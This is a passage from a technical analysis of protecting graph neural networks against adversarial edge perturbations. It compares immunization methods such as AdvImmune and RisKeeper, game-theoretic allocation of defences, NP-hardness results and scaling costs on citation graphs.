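Protection works differently in the contagious-attack game than in a GNN. In the game, a node with enough resources is safe whatever happens to its neighbours, but an immune node in a GNN can still be affected by attacks on its neighbours. The game's defender also knows which node the attacker chose, while a GNN operator may not know which edges are false.

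The Critical Node Game has the most detailed payoffs. A node gives the defender its full value if neither side selects it, less if the defender protects it unnecessarily, still less if the defender protects it during an attack, and least if an attack succeeds. The loss from unnecessary protection would be worth borrowing, because neither immunization nor RisKeeper accounts for the inconvenience to legitimate users. But Dragotto and colleagues add up the payoffs node by node without using the graph's edges, so the network's structure matters only through the value assigned to each node.

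The contagious-attack game also adds up losses over the nodes the attack reaches. Adding losses is the main obstacle to using either payoff for a GNN. In the opening example, two false neighbours scoring −2 together flipped the prediction. Neither edge flips it alone, so adding their separate effects would miss the attack. With hostile nodes scoring −4, either edge flips the prediction alone, so adding their effects would count two errors instead of one.

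The effects of edges aren't additive even in π-PPNP, because each edge change alters the weights in the margin. Adding losses is more reasonable when the defender wants to protect a few accounts in distant parts of the graph and an attack on one barely affects the others. The two-account game could then be a fair approximation, with each account's value set by the harm of misclassifying it.

No published paper appears to solve a mixed-strategy allocation game with a GNN's loss as the payoff, though one may exist under another name in machine learning, operations research or computer security. Cunningham and Tucker come closest, and a GNN's loss could replace the cascade payoff in their game. For evasion attacks, running the trained model once on an altered graph would give the payoff for one combination of defender and attacker choices.

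Solving the game would still be difficult. One common approach is to start with a few strategies for each side, solve that small game, add each side's best reply, and repeat. *Modelling Network Resilience* (2026) describes this approach for a general network game in which finding a best reply is computationally hard. The worst-case algorithm for π-PPNP wouldn't directly provide the attacker's reply, because it finds the worst changes for one mask, while an attacker facing random locks needs one set of changes that works well across many masks.

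### Uncertainty about the attacker

A defender may not know the attacker's goal, budget or view of the system. If the goal is unknown, the defender can model the problem as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker wants whatever is worst for the defender. In the two-account game, guarding the account worth 3 with probability ¾ limits the average loss to ¾, whatever the attacker wants. This strategy can lose more than necessary. If the defender knew that the attacker only wanted the account worth 1, guarding that account would prevent any loss.

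Dragotto and colleagues instead have the defender estimate the attacker's objective, costs and budget from monitoring data. A good estimate could help the defender use protection more efficiently. However, each equilibrium depends on one assumed objective and budget, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker with different ones. When the game has several equilibria, Dragotto and colleagues select the best one for the defender, which is optimistic because the attacker may not play the corresponding strategy.

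Mistakes about the budget or about secrecy can make randomization worse than a fixed choice. Suppose the defender in the two-account game can't rule out an attacker who is able to attack both accounts. The random guard then loses 1.5 on average against that attacker, the same as if the attacker had seen the guard's position. A fixed guard on the account worth 3 loses 1 in every case. If $r$ is the probability that the attacker can either attack both accounts or see the guard, randomizing is better when

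$$\tfrac34(1-r)+\tfrac32\,r<1, \qquad\text{that is, when } r<\tfrac13.$$

Above one third, the fixed guard is better. The threshold would differ in a real graph, but the defender would face the same choice. Randomization works only if the attacker has a limited budget and can't find out which nodes or pairs the defender has chosen. A fixed allocation that is good in the worst case requires only that the defender's assumed limit on the attacker's budget is correct.

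## Why the best allocation is hard to compute

Finding the best fixed allocation is computationally hard. AdvImmune and RisKeeper both approximate it, partly because of the problem itself and partly because of the methods they use.

### Too many allocations to try

A defender who can immunize $D$ of $N$ nodes has $\binom{N}{D}$ choices. A defender who immunizes $D$ node pairs instead has $\binom{N^2}{D}$, if each direction counts separately. The table gives the totals for Citeseer, which has 2,110 nodes and therefore 4,452,100 positions in its adjacency matrix.

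| Protection budget | Ways to choose nodes | Ways to choose node pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 million | about $10^{13}$ |
| 11 | about $10^{29}$ | about $3 \times 10^{65}$ |
| 5% (105 nodes or 222,605 pairs) | about $10^{180}$ | a number with about 384,000 digits |

If evaluating one allocation took a second, trying every set of three nodes would take about 50 years, and every set of four about 26,000 years. An evaluation would take longer than a second, though. Bojchevski and Günnemann report a few seconds for a worst-case calculation with 10,000 modifiable edges, and one evaluation on Citeseer takes 30 such calculations with millions of modifiable pairs.

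A problem with many options isn't necessarily hard. If each lock's value didn't depend on the other locks, the defender could sort the locks by value and take the top $D$. The attacker also has a huge number of options, but when budgets are local, policy iteration finds the worst graph after a few rounds.

### The attacker's problem inside the defender's

To evaluate even one allocation, the defender has to find the worst attack against it. The difficulty of finding that attack depends on the type of attack budget.

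With local budgets in a PageRank model, the attacker can treat each node separately. Lowering one node's value can only lower the values of others, so the best changes at different nodes never conflict. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that policy iteration reaches the optimum in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the size of the graph. Each step takes longer on a larger graph, but the total time is still polynomial, growing no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

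Under a global budget, each change leaves less budget for the others. Suppose an attacker can make two changes in total. Connecting the target to either of two mildly hostile nodes lowers its margin by 1. Connecting the target to a neutral node $i$ does nothing by itself. Connecting $i$ to a very hostile node also does nothing by itself, because the target's walk never reaches $i$. Together, these last two changes lower the margin by 5. An attacker who twice picks the best single change lowers the margin by only 2. If each node had its own budget, policy iteration would connect $i$ to the very hostile node because that lowers the value of $i$, and connecting the target to $i$ would then lower the target's margin.

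Bojchevski and Günnemann state that the problem is NP-hard when the budget is global. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Their argument uses the Link Building problem, which asks which $k$ new links to a web page would raise its PageRank the most. Two further results carry over from Link Building to the PageRank problem, both under standard assumptions in complexity theory. The problem is W[1]-hard, so the power of the graph size in the running time probably has to grow with the budget, and a small budget makes the problem only somewhat easier. It also has no fully polynomial approximation scheme, which would get within any chosen percentage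 of the optimum in time polynomial in both the graph size and the inverse of the error. A coarser guarantee might still be possible.

These statements cover a general problem in which the walk can restart anywhere. Finding the worst-case margin of a single target is a special case, but it is no easier. Any Link Building problem can be converted to this case by adding a target with fixed edges to every other node and no incoming edges. A walk from the target reaches a random node on its first step, so minimizing the target's margin amounts to solving the original problem.

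With a global budget, Bojchevski and Günnemann calculate a bound instead. They give each modifiable pair an on/off switch in a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. Counting the switches exactly would require quadratic constraints, so they replace these with one linear constraint. It counts a change at node $i$ as roughly

$$\frac{x_i}{\bar{x}_i},$$

where $x_i$ now measures how often the walk visits $i$ under the attack, and $\bar{x}_i$ is an upper limit on that figure. If the walk visits a node a quarter as often as the limit allows, each change there uses a quarter of a unit, and a budget of 5 appears to allow 20 changes. The bound is safe but can be very pessimistic. A defender who ranked locks by how much they raised it might choose locks that tighten the bound without making any node safer. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by testing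 without a global budget.

Unequal costs complicate even the local problem. Suppose the attacker has a budget of 4 at a node. One change costs 3 and does 10 units of damage, and two others cost 2 each and do 6 units each. The first change does the most damage and has the best ratio of damage to cost, but it leaves too little budget for either of the others, which together do 12 units. Choosing the most damaging set of changes within a budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general but usually manageable when costs are small whole numbers. The version of policy iteration for unequal costs in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* could serve as the inner step for cost allocation with local budgets.

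### Protections that only work together

Even with a perfect solver for the attacker's problem, the defender would have to choose a set of protections, and the value of each depends on which others are chosen. For example, a node might have a margin of 1, and the attacker might be able to make one of two edge changes, each of which would lower the margin by 2.

| Protected pairs | Worst-case margin | Gain from the last lock |
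|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | |
| One | −1 | 0 |
| Both | +1 | 2 |

The first lock achieves nothing because the attacker uses the other change. The second lock makes the node safe. The returns increase, whereas the usual guarantee for greedy selection requires them to diminish. A function $f$ of a set of protections is submodular if, whenever $S$ is contained in $T$ and $e$ is in neither,

$$f(S \cup \{e\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{e\}) - f(T).$$

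In words, adding $e$ to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger one. If $f$ is submodular, starts at zero and never falls when the defender adds protection, then by a classical theorem greedy selection achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. In the example, adding the second lock gains 0 when there are no other locks and 2 when the first is already in place, so the objective isn't submodular and the theorem doesn't apply.

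Exact greedy selection can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best value. Suppose the defender has two locks, and the graph also contains two other pairs worth 0.1 each. Greedy selection takes these two, for a total of 0.2, and misses the combination worth 2. If the two pairs were worth 0.001 each, it would achieve a thousandth of the best value.

AdvImmune-Edge might do better here because its estimate ignores the attacker's response. It would estimate a large gain from locking the pair that the attacker currently uses. After the next refresh of the attack, it would estimate the same gain for the other pair and lock that as well. But if the attacker had ten equivalent changes and the defender could lock only two, overestimating the gain in this way would waste both locks.

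The lazy update in AdvImmune-Node also relies on diminishing returns, because it is safe only if the old gains recorded for the other candidates can't be lower than their true gains. Suppose immunizing hostile node X gains 3, immunizing Z gains 1, and immunizing Y gains nothing while the attacker can use X instead. The algorithm picks X, and the true gain from Y rises to 2. The recorded gain for Y is still 0, so the algorithm recalculates Z, finds it still gains 1, and picks it. A full update would have picked Y. Tao and colleagues found no loss of this kind in their test with 11 nodes.

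It is unclear how often real graphs contain protections that only work together. In the immunization tests, the number of robust nodes generally grows more slowly as the budget increases. However, greedy selection takes the easy gains first, so this slowdown doesn't rule out valuable combinations that the greedy method never tried. *Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness on Graphs* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the conference paper, also describes sudden jumps in the number of robust nodes. These occur because a node counts as robust only once its margin is above zero. Several locks might bring a node close to that threshold without changing the count, and one more lock might then push it over.

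On a small graph, AdvImmune-Node could be compared directly with the best allocation by evaluating every option. The Karate club network has 34 nodes, so there are only 561 ways to immunize two of them and 46,376 ways to immunize four. For somewhat larger graphs, integer programming might work. With only local budgets, the attacker's problem is a linear program, so a defender could replace it with its dual, as Zhou and Vorobeychik did, and add a yes-or-no variable for each node or pair that could be immunized. A general solver could then prove that an allocation is optimal. Citeseer would need 2,110 such variables for nodes, or about 4.5 million for pairs, along with millions of constraints.

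### A choice that has to survive every attack

The defender must determine whether some protection keeps the result good enough against every attack within the budget. This can be harder than a problem in NP, because checking a proposed protection means showing that none of those attacks succeeds.

Such two-level problems form the class $\Sigma_2^P$. A problem is in this class if a computer with an instant solver for NP problems could check a proposed answer in polynomial time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problem is harder than any problem in NP unless $\Sigma_2^P$ and NP are the same class, which most computer scientists doubt.

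*Modelling Network Resilience*, a May 2026 paper on general network security, proves results of this kind for a game that does not involve GNNs. A defender places $k$ controllers on the nodes of a network, and an attacker deletes $\ell$ nodes. A remaining node survives if it has a path to a remaining controller, and the defender wants as many survivors as possible.

Suppose an attacker can delete one node from a row of five, and two of the nodes have controllers. If the controllers are at the two ends, then whichever node the attacker deletes, the other four survive. If they are on the second and fourth nodes, the attacker can delete the second, which also cuts off the first, and only three survive.

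| Version of the game | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Defender responds to a known attack | Linear time |
| Attacker responds to a known defence | NP-complete |
| Attacker moves first | NP-complete |
| Defender moves first | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Attacker responds to a randomized defence | NP-complete |
| Defender responds to a randomized attack | NP-complete |

Responding to a known attack is easy because the defender can see which parts of the network are still connected and put controllers in the largest ones. Finding the best attack is hard because the effect of deleting one node depends on which others are deleted. The proof uses the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains $t$ nodes that are all joined to each other. It turns each edge into an extra node connected only to the edge's two endpoints. When $t = 4$, for example, deleting four endpoints cuts off six extra nodes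 only if the four were all joined to each other. An attacker who could always find the best deletions could therefore solve the clique problem.

Immunization has the same two-level form. It belongs to $\Sigma_2^P$ as long as the classifier runs in polynomial time, but this is only an upper limit on its difficulty. The controller game doesn't prove that immunization is equally hard, because an attacker can delete a controller but can't remove a lock, and because survival in the game depends on paths rather than classification margins. A hardness proof for GNNs would need a way to turn every instance of a known hard problem into a graph, a model and a set of budgets.

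The difficulty also depends on the type of attack budget. With only local budgets, policy iteration can check a proposed set of locks in polynomial time, so immunization as Tao and colleagues tested it is in NP and can't be $\Sigma_2^P$-complete unless NP = $\Sigma_2^P$. With a global budget, policy iteration no longer provides this polynomial-time check.

The clique argument extends to one version of node immunization. Suppose the attacker can connect each ordinary node to either of two hostile nodes, may add only one of these edges, and can change nothing else. Different ordinary nodes may share hostile nodes. An ordinary node is safe only if it is immune or both of its hostile nodes are. A defender who can immunize four nodes can protect six ordinary nodes only by immunizing four hostile nodes such that every two of them threaten a common ordinary node. This is the clique problem, with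 hostile nodes as its nodes and ordinary nodes as its edges. The same reasoning works for larger budgets. Node immunization is therefore NP-hard if any set of node pairs may be modifiable, which Bojchevski and Günnemann's formulation allows. The argument doesn't cover Tao and colleagues' tests, where the attacker could change nearly any pair.

Hardness results describe the worst possible graphs, and real ones may be easier. In the controller game, the best attack on a known defence can be found in polynomial time if the network resembles a tree. The time grows with $9^w$, where the treewidth $w$ measures how far the network is from being a tree. At $w = 10$ that factor is about 3.5 billion, and a citation graph could have a much larger treewidth. Even for tree-like networks, the paper only conjectures that the defender's problem is easy. An algorithm that worked through the network piece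 by piece would wrongly let the defender choose later controllers after seeing earlier parts of the attack.

The best randomized allocation also becomes harder to compute as the network grows. In the cascading-failure game of Cunningham and Tucker, each side picks two nodes. With 25 nodes, each side has 300 choices, so the table of outcomes has 90,000 entries. With 1,000 nodes, it has about 250 billion. Cunningham and Tucker treat 25 nodes as near the upper limit for an exact solution. They also mention a power-grid study with 177 targets that reduced roughly 15,000 actions per side to 40 and finally to 9.

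Given the full table, linear programming solves a zero-sum game in time polynomial in the table's size, but the table is very large. The common remedy of starting with a few strategies and adding best replies can also fail. *Modelling Network Resilience* gives the example of a network in which every node is joined to every other and each side picks half of the nodes. The optimal strategies use every possible half, which for 20 nodes means 184,756 sets.

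### Fractions and yes-or-no decisions

Gradient methods work with continuous numbers, but edges and locks are yes-or-no choices. A mask entry of 0.5 would cancel half of an attacker's change, which no real lock does. Tao and colleagues therefore use the gradient only to rank the locks and apply each one in full. Liao and colleagues have this problem only on the attacker's side, because the costs on the defender's side can take any value in a range.

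The random draws that turn RisKeeper's fractional attack into real edge changes can leave part of the attacker's budget unused. Suppose the budget allows one change, and the fractional solution gives each of two possible changes a value of 0.5. A draw selects neither change with probability 1/4, one change with probability 1/2, and both with probability 1/4. Selecting both exceeds the budget, so the algorithm draws again. A third of the accepted attacks therefore change nothing.

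The error is smaller in a large attack. Suppose the fractional solution assigns low probabilities to many possible changes, each using the same amount of budget, and the expected total of about 200 changes uses the whole budget. The number of changes then has a standard deviation of about 14 across draws. Rejecting every draw above 200 brings the average down to roughly 190, so the simulated attacker leaves about 5% of its budget unused. Keeping the most damaging of many valid draws would reduce the error.

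Gradient search can add to the error from rounding, because the loss of a GCN has many local peaks and the search can stop at any of them. Liao and colleagues call the rounded attack near optimal, but they don't prove how close it is to the optimum.

### Running times and graph sizes

The table gives the running times that the papers state. $K$ is the number of classes, and $T$ is the time for one worst-case calculation. $D_E$ and $D_V$ are the numbers of pairs and nodes to protect.

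| Method | Stated running time | Largest graph tested |
|---|---|---|
| AdvImmune-Edge | $O(cK^2T + D_E N^2)$, with $c$ about 100 | 3,069 nodes |
| AdvImmune-Node | $O(d\,D_V K^2 T)$, with $d$ usually 1 or 2 | 3,069 nodes |
| RisKeeper | $O(N^2 + \lvert E\rvert DHF)$ | Amazon Computers, over 13,000 nodes in its usual versions |

$O(\cdot)$ describes how the time grows, leaving out constant factors. In the last row, $D$, $H$ and $F$ are the numbers of input features, hidden units and outputs in the GCN. RisKeeper's figure covers one attack step and one update of the costs, but the full algorithm repeats both many times. The formula for AdvImmune-Node leaves out the first pass over the candidates. On Citeseer, with 500 candidates, that pass would take more calculations in the worst case than all the later selections at a 5% budget.

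In the journal article, Tao and colleagues give $T$ as $O(N^3)$ because computing the PageRank matrix requires inverting an $N \times N$ matrix. The conference paper gives $O(N^2)$ for the same model. The larger figure is more realistic for standard inversion methods, since $N^2$ is only the number of entries in the inverse. Doubling the number of nodes makes an inversion take eight times as long. If the defender still protects 5% of nodes, AdvImmune-Node must also choose twice as many nodes, so it takes 16 times as long.

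OGB-arXiv has 169,343 nodes, about 80 times as many as Citeseer. An inversion that took one second on Citeseer would take about six days on OGB-arXiv. The resulting matrix would have 28.7 billion entries and fill about 115 gigabytes at four bytes each. RisKeeper would have the same memory problem, because it stores a number for every node pair.

The Reddit graph in the AdvImmune papers is a small extract, although the papers describe their test graphs as "real large-scale networks". Tao and colleagues sampled 10,000 nodes, kept the four largest classes and their neighbours, and used the largest connected part of what remained. According to the conference paper, they did this because π-PPNP is difficult to apply to large graphs.

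Much of this computation looks avoidable. Bojchevski and Günnemann solve a sparse system of equations instead of inverting the matrix, which is much faster when most nodes have few edges. One solution gives the margins of all nodes for a given pair of classes, and a second gives the time that walks from all the targets spend at each node. Together these provide everything in the formula for the value of a lock. The algorithm also doesn't need to score every node pair. If the attacker can add any edge, the most damaging new neighbours are the nodes with the lowest values, so one sorted list would be enough for the whole graph. The algorithm can skip pairs that the current attack leaves unchanged, because their value is zero.

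Such an implementation should let AdvImmune-Edge handle much larger graphs. AdvImmune-Node would benefit too, but it would still have to recalculate the worst case at least once per chosen node. Protecting 5% of OGB-arXiv means choosing 8,467 nodes, and each choice requires a separate calculation for every pair of classes.

An ordinary GCN has no exact worst-case calculation to speed up. A defender could use a scalable attack as the inner step, such as PRBCD, which searches one random block of node pairs at a time instead of all $N^2$. Any attack it finds shows that the worst case is at least that bad, and a certificate limits how much worse it can be. These bounds may be too loose to show which allocation is better. For example, if the total worst-case margin is between 90 and 120 under one allocation and between 100 and 110 under another, either could be better.
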